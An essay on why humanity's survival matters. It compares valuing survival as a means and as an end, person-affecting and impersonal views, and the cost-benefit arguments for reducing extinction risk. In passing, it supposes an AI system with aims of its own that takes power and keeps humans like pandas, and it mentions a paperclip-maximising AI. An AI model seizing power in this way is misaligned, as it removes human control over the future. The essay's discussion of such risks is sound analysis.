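# Reasons to prevent existential catastrophe: survival as a means, survival as an end, and human flourishing

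## What is to be saved, and two ways of valuing it

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. Philosophers who study the subject worry most about new technologies such as nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced AI. Many people think humanity should do more to prevent such an event, but they disagree about why. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die, many of them horribly and too soon, even if humanity never goes extinct. So the deaths can't be all that makes extinction terrible. Extinction also leaves no one to outlive the dead, and it takes some argument to explain why that matters so much. Some philosophers point to the good lives that later people would lead. Others think of humanity as a valuable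 thing that already exists and is worth conserving. A few doubt that its end would be bad at all.

These reasons lead to different decisions. Take two people, Ines and Tom, who both want to prevent extinction. Ines wants the eight billion people now alive to live out their lives, while Tom wants the trillions of people who could come later to exist. Suppose a technology would stop ageing if it worked and kill everyone if it failed. The chance of failure is 10% today, and eighty years of safety research would reduce it to 5%. Ines would launch today, because that would give everyone now alive a 90% chance of a far longer life, and most of them would die of other causes during an eighty-year wait. Tom supposes that ten trillion people could live in the future, so reducing the risk by five percentage points would save 500 billion lives in expectation (the number of lives times the change in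 probability), about sixty times the present population. He would wait, even for a much smaller reduction in risk.

Ines and Tom accept the same probabilities, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has in effect argued for both of their positions. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only existing people and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) counts everyone who might ever live and calls a delay of several million years "brief". The papers don't contradict each other, since he is explicit in each about whose interests he is counting.

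### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom also gave the standard definition of an existential risk, as one that could bring "Earth-originating intelligent life" to a premature end, or could leave it alive with most of its potential for a good future permanently lost. An existential catastrophe happens if such a risk comes true.

The word "premature" is needed because humanity will eventually end whatever anyone does. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, remarks that if humanity lasted as long as thermodynamics allows, its extinction would not be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to decisions. Bostrom writes "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than *Homo sapiens* because a species can change. If people's descendants altered themselves until biologists would class them as a different species, that might be a fine outcome. Bostrom thinks that permanently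 ruling out such a change could be an existential catastrophe.

The part about potential covers catastrophes that leave people alive. Suppose one government takes control of the whole world, with enough surveillance to defeat any revolt, and keeps most people in misery for as long as the species lasts. Humanity survives, and its population may even grow, but almost everything good that people could have done with the future is out of reach. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), draws a comparison with a single life, classing a lifetime prison sentence with death because both end a person's chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, adds a stranger case, in which an AI system with aims of its own takes power and keeps some humans around much as humans keep giant pandas.

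A week after the dictatorship takes power, no one can be sure that it will last. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the value of the future, then, as Greaves points out, no one can yet know whether one has happened. If the regime fell after thirty years, the takeover would turn out not to have been an existential catastrophe. She prefers to look at the expected value of the future, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. On that approach, the takeover can count as a catastrophe as soon as escape becomes very unlikely.

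There is also the matter of what the dictator wants. As *Beyond Existential Risk* observes, a society under a permanent dictator could in principle be anything from extremely bad to extremely good, depending on the dictator's aims. So permanence isn't enough, and somebody has to judge how good the resulting lives and institutions are. Bostrom accepts that his concept is partly evaluative. He divides existential catastrophes into four classes:

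- human extinction;
- permanent stagnation, where humanity survives but never gets close to the greatest technological capability it could have had;
- flawed realization, where it gets there in a way that is dismal and beyond repair;
- subsequent ruination, where it gets there in good order and later loses its prospects for good.

A historian with no moral opinions could in principle identify extinction or stagnation, but identifying a flawed realization requires some view of what would have been better. Bostrom adds that the definition of an existential catastrophe does not imply that it is bad, since one might prevent a worse one.

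### Means, ends and a wedding ring

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces an old distinction with a chain of questions. Someone asked why it is good to help people in need may answer that it meets those people's needs. Asked why that is good, they may say that it brings pleasure. If the questions continue, at some point the only answer left is that it just is good. Things earlier in the chain have instrumental value because they lead to something else of value. The thing at the end has final value, which is value for its own sake. (Many forum writers call it terminal value, and older philosophers usually called it intrinsic value.) A thing can have both kinds of value. Health is useful, and plenty of people would want it even if it weren't.

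Ines and Tom both value the survival of humanity as a means (instrumental value), not as an end (final value). Ines ultimately cares about how things go for people now alive, and Tom ultimately cares about good lives, whoever lives them. Each wants the species to continue because those lives require it. Someone who agrees with the philosopher Johann Frick that humanity is itself a thing to conserve would disagree with both. Suppose that everyone now alive reached a happy old age, nobody had children, and nobody minded. Ines would have nothing to regret, Tom would regret all the people who never lived, and a follower of Frick would regret the loss of humanity, even if an equally happy species were ready to take its place.

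That last attitude need not be confused, because valuing humanity for its own sake doesn't imply that anything just like humans would do as well. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard 1996, first published in 1983) explains why by separating two contrasts that philosophers had treated as one. The first is between valuing a thing as an end and valuing it as a means. The second is between the value a thing has in itself and the value it gets from something outside it. A thing could therefore be good for its own sake because of its relations to other things.

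The owner of a wedding ring, for example, would not exchange it for a copy with the same weight of gold and the same scratches. The original differs in its history, which is a relation to a person and a day, yet the owner need not be using the ring for anything. Fletcher (2008), in *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value*, treats sentimental value generally as final value that rests on who owned, gave or used an object. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, make the same case with a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. They concede that an admirer might want the dress as a link to her, but argue that this desire can explain how the admirer came to value the dress without making it a mere tool.

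Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, interprets the ring differently. Her character Rudolph values his ring for the sake of his marriage, so he values it neither for its effects nor for its own sake. She concludes that there must be a further way of valuing something, which is for the sake of something else but not as a means to it. This seems right about some rings, such as those that their owners put away after a divorce. The difference between the accounts matters less for the question of survival than one might expect, because both give the owner a reason other than usefulness to keep this particular ring.

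The distinction affects which successors would be good enough. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms, in which billions of minds copied long ago from human brains run on computers and keep a psychology much like that of people today. Has humanity survived? Mogensen suggests that someone who wants to conserve an existing thing of value will look for similarity to present people and reject descendants who have become radically alien. Someone who cares about the values that will govern the future can accept very alien descendants, so long as they changed for good reasons. Both might say that humanity matters for its own sake, but they would oppose different futures.

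Korsgaard's argument for her conclusion is more doubtful. She held that things can be good as ends because people take an interest in them. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that this confuses what gives a thing value with the features people value it for. The rules of chess come from human convention, but a move is legal because of where the pieces stand. On their account, even if all value comes from human concern, something could still be bad about a world with no humans left to be concerned. People's present attitudes may give value even to situations in which those attitudes would be different, presumably including situations in which nobody is left to have any.

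### Good lives, and whose lives count

Ines and Tom both appeal to lives going well, and philosophers have three standard accounts of what that means. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than pain. Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick stated this view most thoroughly. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want, or would want if they were well informed. Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. These might include knowledge, friendship, beauty, freedom, achievement and peace, all of which appear on the philosopher William Frankena's longer list of things good in themselves.

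The three accounts agree about most lives but disagree about a permanent dictatorship that keeps its subjects content. Suppose the regime drugs the water, teaches every child to want only what it provides, and suppresses all science. A hedonist will find little wrong with the average subject's life, though they may think a freer society would have been happier. A desire theorist who counts the desires people actually have will also find little wrong, while one who counts only informed desires will find a great deal wrong. On an objective list that includes freedom and knowledge, the subjects have lost things that contentment cannot replace. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought it incredible that a world of pleasure without knowledge, love or beauty could be better than a world with all of these and slightly less pleasure. Anyone who agrees with him has a reason to call the contented dictatorship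 a catastrophe.

A separate question is whose lives to count. On a person-affecting view, we judge outcomes by the interests of particular people, by which Bostrom means people who already exist. On an impersonal view, we also count the interests of possible future people, even when present choices decide whether they ever exist. Ines takes the person-affecting view and Tom the impersonal one.

A person-affecting view can count what existing people want for others as well as how long they live themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong thread about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that sums of life-years leave out ordinary living people's desires for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Because existing people hold these desires, a desire theorist can count them without giving any weight to people who may never be born. Ines's case for launching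 is weaker if the people she speaks for would rather leave a safe world to their grandchildren than live for centuries themselves.

### What a justification has to settle

To act on a reason for preventing existential catastrophe, we need to know how bad extinction would be. Ines counts the loss as the rest of the eight billion lives now being lived, which is enormous but limited. Tom thinks nearly all of the loss lies in people who do not yet exist. Extinction might also be good overall. Greaves notes that views which give strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to count early extinction as bad, and that some writers think animals would gain more from humanity's end than people would lose.

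It also has to distinguish between the futures in which people survive, which a judgment about extinction doesn't do. Ines has no reason to prevent a dictatorship that begins after everyone now alive is dead, unless people now alive care about it, whereas Tom has reason to prevent it whenever it begins. But he needs an account of well-being before he can say how much its contented subjects have lost. Someone who values humanity for its own sake has to decide whether a species that is safe and numerous but permanently unfree is still what they wanted to preserve.

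How much sacrifice or delay is worth accepting to lower the risk depends not only on how bad extinction would be, but also on what people give up by being careful and who gives it up. Ines thinks extinction would be a horror, but she would still launch at a 10% risk because waiting would deprive most of the people she cares about of the long lives they might have had. When caution doesn't shorten anyone's life, she and Tom can work together. They could both vote for a programme that detects new pandemics early and would disagree only about its budget. Ines would stop funding it when the money could do more for living people in some other way, while Tom would want to continue well past that point.

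## Survival as a means to whatever one values

Ines and Tom can vote for the same pandemic programme because each needs humanity to survive in order to get something else. Leech (2018), in *Existential risk as common cause*, argues that almost everyone is in that position, whatever they value. His example is someone who thinks that art is the only thing that makes life worth living. Such a person might spend their days in galleries, take a well-paid job to fund artists, or campaign for public spending on the arts. But nobody can enjoy art once everybody is dead, so they also have a reason to care about ways the world might end. The argument runs:

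1. Aesthetic experience has final value.
2. Extinction would destroy all aesthetic experience and prevent any more.
3. So reducing the risk of extinction is good, if only because it protects the conditions for aesthetic experience.

The same reasoning applies to things other than art, so Leech replaces art with a blank. He fills the blank from a list by the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, which has well over a hundred entries, from abundance and achievement to wealth and wisdom. People who value different things can work together without first settling their disagreement.

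The second premise has to be true of each thing on the list, but it isn't true of some. The list includes nature, most of which would survive the end of humanity. (Leech's own premise is about the extinction of all life, which is less likely.) The list also includes peace, which a planet without people would have if peace only means the absence of war. The argument works best for things that somebody has to do or experience.

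The argument also applies to bad things. A commenter on Leech's post argued that, by the same reasoning, extinction is good because it would end all cruelty, which is bad in itself. Leech doubted that many people care about preventing such things above all else. The commenter replied that people agree more about what is bad than about what is good, and that the question is how much weight to give each. That seems right, since someone who loves art and hates cruelty has a reason on each side, and the argument doesn't show which is stronger.

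### Who can ignore the argument

Leech is 70% confident in the argument and lists the people who can ignore it. They include people who are well over 99% sure that nothing can affect the chance of extinction, egoists, and those who hold that duties to family and neighbours outweigh duties to any number of strangers. Nihilists can also ignore it because they think nothing has moral value. So can people who refuse to make moral decisions by multiplying probabilities and values, and "satisficers", who think that having enough of the good matters a great deal but having more doesn't matter at all.

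Many other people accept that a value matters but deny that they have to bring about more of it. Leech borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between honouring a value and promoting it. Someone who honours honesty tells the truth, while someone who promotes it tries to increase honesty in the world and might tell a lie if that made ten other people more truthful. Extinction would be a disaster for the promoter's project, but it wouldn't make the person who honours honesty dishonest. Kantians, Aristotelians and some religious believers honour values in this way. The argument gives them no reason to act unless preventing extinction is itself one of their duties or virtues, perhaps as a form of generosity. Leech says he doesn't know how common such people are, and one commenter suspected that most resistance to working on extinction comes from this view.

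The list also includes people who think that life is generally bad for those who live it, or that humans do more harm than good. A deep ecologist, who values the natural world apart from its use to people, might welcome the end of humanity. Leech replied that this person would be hoping for a catastrophe that killed every human but spared the rest of life, and would still have to oppose catastrophes that kill everything. Another commenter added that the brightening sun will wipe out most plants and animals in 500 million to a billion years unless someone shades the planet or moves the species elsewhere. Leech wasn't sure this would persuade a deep ecologist, who may value whatever nature does without us, including dying out.

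Leech once exempted people who are nearly certain that extinction won't happen. He withdrew the exemption because of an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that if extinction is very unlikely, the future is probably very long, so there is more to lose. If the risk stays constant at 1% per century, humanity can expect about 100 more centuries, and at 0.1% about 1,000. Removing a tenth of this century's risk gains a tenth of a century in expectation in both cases, because the longer future exactly offsets the smaller risk. Leech also decided against exempting people who take a person-affecting view, because he thought a roughly 1% chance of extinction in the next eighty years might be enough to give them a reason to act.

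### From a reason to a priority

Survival is necessary for art but not sufficient. A permanent dictatorship that banned painting and music would deprive an art lover of as much as extinction would. So the argument also applies to some existential catastrophes that leave people alive, but which ones depends on what a person values.

A reason to prevent extinction is also not necessarily a reason to prioritize it above everything else. Leech says that his argument is only interesting if it can show that preventing extinction is the most important thing to do. For that, extinction has to be fairly likely fairly soon, and people have to be able to do something about it. He finds it implausible that one lifetime of promoting a good directly could outweigh every future instance of that good, at least for a consequentialist who gives reasonable weight to future lives. But one lifetime of work against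 extinction only slightly changes the probability of extinction, so it doesn't secure every future instance either.

Suppose that a patron can either pay for a hundred paintings or lower the chance of extinction by one in ten million. If humanity would go on to make ten billion more paintings by surviving, lowering the risk is worth a thousand paintings in expectation, and the patron should do that. If it would make only five hundred million, lowering the risk is worth fifty, and the patron should pay for the hundred paintings instead. Vasco Grilo, in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, gives a reason to take smaller estimates seriously. Preventing extinction in the near term makes worthless futures less likely, but it needn't make enormously valuable ones much more likely. Grilo guesses that most of the probability moves to futures only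 slightly better than early extinction. For example, a civilisation that barely survives one engineered plague might well die in the next.

Commenters on Leech's post raise a more practical version of the same problem. One compared costs for someone who counts only people now alive, citing a model on which reducing existential risk costs $100,000 per life saved, against $3,500 for the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets. Another cited an estimate of between $3 and $1,000 per life for work on AI safety. With estimates that far apart, nobody can decide where to donate from Leech's argument alone. Leech similarly says that if organisations working to prevent extinction ran out of useful ways to spend money, most people could go back to promoting their own goal directly.

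### Could survival be bad on balance?

For someone who mainly wants to reduce suffering, humanity's survival may be a drawback, since people who don't exist can't suffer or make others suffer. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, shows that those who hope for a long happy future face a related problem, because they might make the future long without making it happy. If a surviving humanity has an 80% chance of a happy future and a 20% chance of a miserable one, each percentage point cut from extinction risk adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of a long happy future and 0.2 to the chance of a long miserable one.

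Whether to accept that exchange depends partly on one's attitude to risk. Suppose that survival brings a 60% chance of a future worth 100 and a 40% chance of one worth −100. The expected value is 20, which favors survival. A cautious person might give the bad outcome extra weight, as if its chance were 55%, which lowers the value to −10. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew argues that if the consequentialism behind the usual case for longtermism is correct, we should use a decision theory that allows this kind of extra weight. He finds that such theories sometimes recommend hastening extinction. A reader could respond by rejecting the decision theory or the consequentialism instead of accepting the recommendation.

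In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the most detailed attempt to show that survival is good on balance. For most of the argument they add up well-being across everyone who will ever live, as the total view does. They think nearly all the value or disvalue at stake lies in futures where humanity's descendants settle other planets, because those futures contain most of the people and animals.

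Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin by imagining the present world on a much larger scale. Most people say they are content with their lives, and suicide accounts for only 1.7% of deaths in the United States, so human lives are probably good on average. Lives on factory farms are probably bad. Wild animals make the total hard to judge, since there are at least a hundred million times as many insects and spiders as people, and many small animals die painfully soon after birth. The total depends on how much an insect counts. The future comes out good when they weight animals by their number of neurons, but bad when they use the square root of that number, which makes an animal with a millionth as many neurons as a person count for a thousandth of a person instead of a millionth. They describe several of their other assumptions as low-confidence and conclude that this method doesn't settle the question.

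Brauner and Grosse-Holz base their main argument on what future people will want. Later generations will have powerful tools, and their values may match those we would hold after long reflection, be irrelevant to them, or be their exact opposite. The paper's authors think the exact opposite is very unlikely. Even an AI that wanted only to fill the universe with paperclips, a standard example in the field, would be indifferent to happy people rather than opposed to them, though it would use their atoms for other things. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect far more effort to go into making good things than into making bad things on purpose. Great harm can still occur as a side effect, as on factory farms, where people want meat and are indifferent to how the animals feel. But effort aimed at producing happiness should produce much more of it per unit of resources than indifference produces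 suffering, so they expect the good futures to be better than the bad futures are bad.

The argument is weaker if good things are harder to create than bad ones. On an objective-list account, a good life might need freedom, knowledge, friendship and several other things together, while severe pain can ruin a life by itself. Future people who shared only some of our values might then produce little good and plenty of bad by our standards. The argument is also unlikely to persuade someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. Even if good futures were a hundred times more likely than bad ones, this person would object to the chance of a bad one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that settling space would be bad in expectation on views that give suffering strong enough priority.

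If humanity died out, another species or an alien civilisation might settle the same planets. Someone who expects human settlement to be bad should probably expect alien settlement to be worse, since aliens are less likely to share our values. This gives the pessimist less reason to prefer extinction, but may not change their preference. Suppose that human settlement is worth −10, alien settlement is worth −15, and the chance of alien settlement after our extinction is one half. Extinction then has an expected value of −7.5, which is still better than −10. For survival to be better, alien settlement would have to be more than twice as bad as human settlement if its chance is one half, and more than ten times as bad if its chance is one tenth.

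Future people might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere in the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suppose a 20% chance that there is something out there to help, in which case a quarter of altruistic effort would go to helping it. They also suppose forty times as much effort for good ends as for bad ones. On those numbers, humanity would prevent about twice as much suffering as it deliberately caused. They call the numbers "wild guesses", and the result reverses if the ratio of good to bad effort is below about twenty to one. The ratio could easily be lower than forty to one if many future altruists think that the way to help is to create more life, including lives that contain suffering.

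Brauner and Grosse-Holz's last argument depends less on distant futures. Most things that could kill everyone, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, are far more likely to kill hundreds of millions and leave survivors. Those survivors might rebuild with crueller values, or develop dangerous technology during an arms race. Work against extinction often prevents these smaller disasters too, and tends to promote cooperation between countries. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate very roughly that the long-term benefit of preventing the smaller disasters is half as large as that of preventing extinction itself. They conclude that the work is roughly neutral even for someone who puts suffering first and expects later generations to disagree with them.

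Writers who do put suffering first are less sure. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote three of them. Lukas Gloor thinks that efforts against extinction, apart from AI alignment, are unpromising for people with such values and may do harm. Brian Tomasik no longer supports reducing extinction risks that don't come from AI, and he advises people who share his values to work on projects that more clearly reduce suffering. David Pearce takes a more favourable view of survival, because he thinks only humans or their successors could end the cruelties of nature. He also doesn't think it fruitful to contemplate destroying civilisation.

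Surveys and animal counts inform only the first of these estimates, which scales up the present world. For the others, both sides rely on judgement. Optimists extrapolate from the decline of violence and the widening of moral concern. Pessimists extrapolate from factory farming, which grew enormously during those same improvements.

### Leaving the choice to later generations

Someone who is unsure whether the future will be good might still want humanity to survive, so that wiser people can decide later. Extinction is irreversible, whereas a surviving civilisation could choose not to settle space, or to stop. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value", and the philosopher William MacAskill has used the idea to argue for preventing extinction.

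Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that survival has some option value but think it is small. To call off the settlement of space for moral reasons, later generations would need good values, a better understanding of the consequences than we have, and enough coordination to stop anyone from setting out alone. People like that would probably have settled space humanely anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by someone indifferent or malicious, who wouldn't use the option.

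They illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose we are evenly split on whether suffering matters most or happiness matters too, and evenly split on whether good or indifferent actors will control the future. That gives four equally likely cases:

| | Indifferent actors | Good actors |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Happiness matters too | −5 | 100 |

The average is −3.75. If good actors discover that suffering matters most, they can call off the settlement, which changes the −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25 but leaves the −100 unchanged. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the option value at 0.07 in a separate model, where they are 90% confident that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9.

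*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* (2023) takes the same objection further, arguing that if the inhabitants of a terrible world had the power and the will to end it, the world would probably not have become so terrible. In a passage included in the post, Gloor complains that the option-value argument protects against suffering only in futures where careful altruists are already in charge, which is where protection is least needed. In another, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni adds that once settlements are light years apart, their inhabitants may be unable to agree on stopping anything. A commenter doubted that careful reflection would be enough even on Earth, because many people might reflect at length and still endorse harsh retribution, or accept vast suffering in exchange for vast happiness.

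Some option value remains despite these objections. Gloor grants that later generations will know more and might discover suffering that only they could relieve. He thinks this raises the importance of preventing extinction quite a bit, though not enough to make it a top priority for someone who thinks it unlikely that creating happiness matters much. The 2023 post recommends putting some effort into improving the quality of the future and explicitly doesn't recommend raising the risk of extinction. Another commenter noticed that these doubts apply much more to extinction than to other existential catastrophes. Someone who expects the future to be bad still has a reason to prevent a permanent tyranny, unless the tyranny would prevent something worse.

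### Which worlds survive

Even if the future is good on average, the futures that a particular project saves may not be. Trammell (2018), in *Which World Gets Saved*, makes this point with two hypotheses about human psychology. One is that violence will keep declining until people live in permanent peace. The other is that some amount of rage is permanent and will keep causing torture and world wars. If the second hypothesis is true and such a future would be worse than no future at all, a war that ends humanity would prevent something worse.

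Suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely, and a peaceful future is worth 100 and a violent one −60. The average is 20, so survival looks worthwhile. Suppose also that there are a hundred worlds of each type. An asteroid is as likely to hit one type as the other, so the worlds saved by deflecting asteroids are worth 20 each on average. But if war would end one of the peaceful worlds and nine of the violent ones, preventing those ten wars would save one world worth 100 and nine worth −60, for an average of −44. A person with these beliefs should fund asteroid defence but not the prevention of nuclear war, although both reduce the risk of extinction.

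The refusal to prevent war depends on violent futures being worse than nothing. If they are worth 20 instead of −60, the worlds saved from war are worth 28 on average, and those saved from asteroids are worth 60. Preventing war is then worth doing, but preventing an equally likely asteroid strike is worth about twice as much.

Commenters raised two good objections. The first was that a nuclear war might start by accident, such as through a false alarm, which would be little evidence of whether people are permanently violent. If each hundred worlds in the original example also had ten accidental wars, prevention would save eleven peaceful worlds and nineteen violent ones, for an average of about −1. Trammell conceded that much of the work against nuclear war also prevents accidents, so it may not differ much from asteroid defence. The second objection was that behaviour depends heavily on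 circumstances and varies from person to person. One leader's decision to launch is weak evidence about what people will be like in ten thousand years, when their institutions and perhaps their brains will have changed, so many of the worlds labelled violent in the example would turn out to be peaceful.

The example also includes only wars that kill everyone. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors, and preventing one of those would spare hundreds of millions of people, even though humanity would survive either way. Someone who accepted every number in the example could still have good reason to pay to prevent nuclear war.

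## Survival for the sake of people alive now

Preventing a nuclear war would save people who are alive today, and that is reason enough to want it, without any theory about distant generations. Several writers think the same is true of existential risk in general. They think the danger to present people is large enough to justify most current proposals for reducing the risk, which would give Ines almost as much reason to act as Tom. But the same concern for people alive now led Ines to accept a 10% chance that an anti-ageing technology kills everyone, and it can justify accepting a much higher chance.

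### What governments should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue for more spending. They use a method that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. An agency estimates what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, either by asking them or by looking at what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death, a sum economists call the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

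The method also needs an estimate of the risk. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They rely mostly on Toby Ord, who estimates a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. An average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. No catastrophe of this size has ever happened, so the estimates are based on near misses, trends and judgement. Shulman and Thornley argue that the estimates needn't be accurate, since it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value.

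They then propose a set of measures for the US government. These include prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect all of it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit works out as follows:

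1. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the measures lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Suppose the government pays all the costs now and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate that US agencies use, leaves $646 billion.
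4. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is $517 billion.

The programme's benefits therefore exceed its cost even if foreigners and future generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, the standard value of $11.8 million per statistical life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

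The result depends on the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley claim that, across a vast number of possible worlds that fit what we know about ours, the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand. If the true figure were one in two thousand, the benefit to living Americans on the cautious assumptions would be about $259 billion, less than the programme's cost. The result also depends on how a life is valued. Some health economists value years of healthy life instead, and at $100,000 per year the benefit is $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American analysts often cite, the benefit would be half that, although Shulman and Thornley believe many of the individual measures would still pass a cost-benefit test.

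The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't depend on the risk of an unprecedented disaster. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century, and by one estimate COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would then be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost.

### Where cost-benefit analysis stops

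Some protection against extinction does little for people alive now. The main example is a refuge, a large bunker whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation afterwards. A refuge would save only a tiny part of the present population, so it is a poor way to save present lives, but it might save everyone who could live later. Shulman and Thornley call such things "pure longtermist goods". (Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a main consideration, or the main one, in important decisions today.)

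A government that shared Tom's values would build refuges and go much further. It might pay researchers large salaries to avoid slightly risky technologies, or cut pensions and medical care to fund its precautions. Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would vote such a government out, and that longtermists shouldn't ask for one. They propose that governments fund whatever passes a cost-benefit test, and that longtermists try to persuade other citizens to care more about the future. The test can count what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments as well as protect themselves. The US Department of Justice has counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of later generations, that would justify spending up to $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

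They also claim, more surprisingly, that this modest policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as Tom's. They expect steeply diminishing returns to spending, partly because precautions overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and better monitoring would halve the chance that an outbreak leads to catastrophe. Either measure alone would reduce the overall risk by half a percentage point, but adding the second would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

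I would be a mistake to lean on that example too heavily.

On Shulman and Thornley's figures, the whole programme would reduce the decade's 1.85% risk by between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points. Most of the danger would remain, and costlier measures could reduce it further. So the claim depends mainly on their judgement that the most effective measures are also cheap enough to pass the test. The two policies would also divide a fixed budget differently. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war this century is fifty times as likely as a nuclear war that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Ines would therefore spend more on preventing nuclear war, while Tom would move some of that money to reducing the risks from AI and pandemics.

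### Whether anyone needs longtermism

In 2022, two writers in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, argued for preventing existential catastrophe for the sake of people alive now, without detailed calculations. The AI safety researcher Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, claimed that a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from AI in his lifetime, and a 0.1% chance of one from biology, would be enough to justify the movement's main practical advice. He thought introductions to the subject should skip future generations and moral philosophy. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* likewise presents reducing existential risk as important without relying on any large philosophical ideas.

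The blogger Alexander (2022), in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, agreed. He cited a forecast that gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, and pointed out that someone under fifty could expect to live to see it. He thought that telling such a person AI might kill them and everyone they know would get their attention better than asking them to care about the year 30,000. He also looked for cases where concern for the far future would change a decision. Suppose we could either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for present people, and only a longtermist has a reason to prefer preventing the war. But Alexander had to choose the numbers carefully to get this result, and he doubted that real choices are often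 like this.

Real choices may look like it more often than he thought, because money spent on existential risk could go to other ways of saving lives. A commenter on Nanda's post supposed that $100 billion would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If we count seven generations of people, that is about $1,800 per life, less than the roughly $4,500 it costs to save a life with seasonal malaria medicine. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, it is $12,500 per life, which is more than the medicine costs. Another commenter thought the same reduction would cost less than $10 billion, or under $1,250 per present life. Ines's choice therefore depends on which estimate is right. Tom would choose the same way under either estimate, because he counts ten trillion future people and would pay only about $10 per life even at the higher cost.

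The philosopher William MacAskill, replying to Alexander, agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he worried about teaching people to support a means without the goal behind it. Environmentalists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s left a movement hostile to one of the best sources of clean energy. Similarly, people who join the cause because they fear dying soon might leave if AI progress slows and the danger recedes. They might also ignore the possibility that AI does what its makers want and someone uses it to lock in bad values that later generations can hardly change. MacAskill thinks this could destroy a large part of the future's expected value, even if it kills nobody now alive.

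He also feared that some of these recruits would change sides. Someone who cares about the present generation may notice that a successful AI could give them an extremely long and happy life, decide that the risk is small by comparison, and try to speed up its development.

### A 97% risk of death

Four years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom worked out the argument that MacAskill had feared. Bostrom expects that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Critics often compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes.

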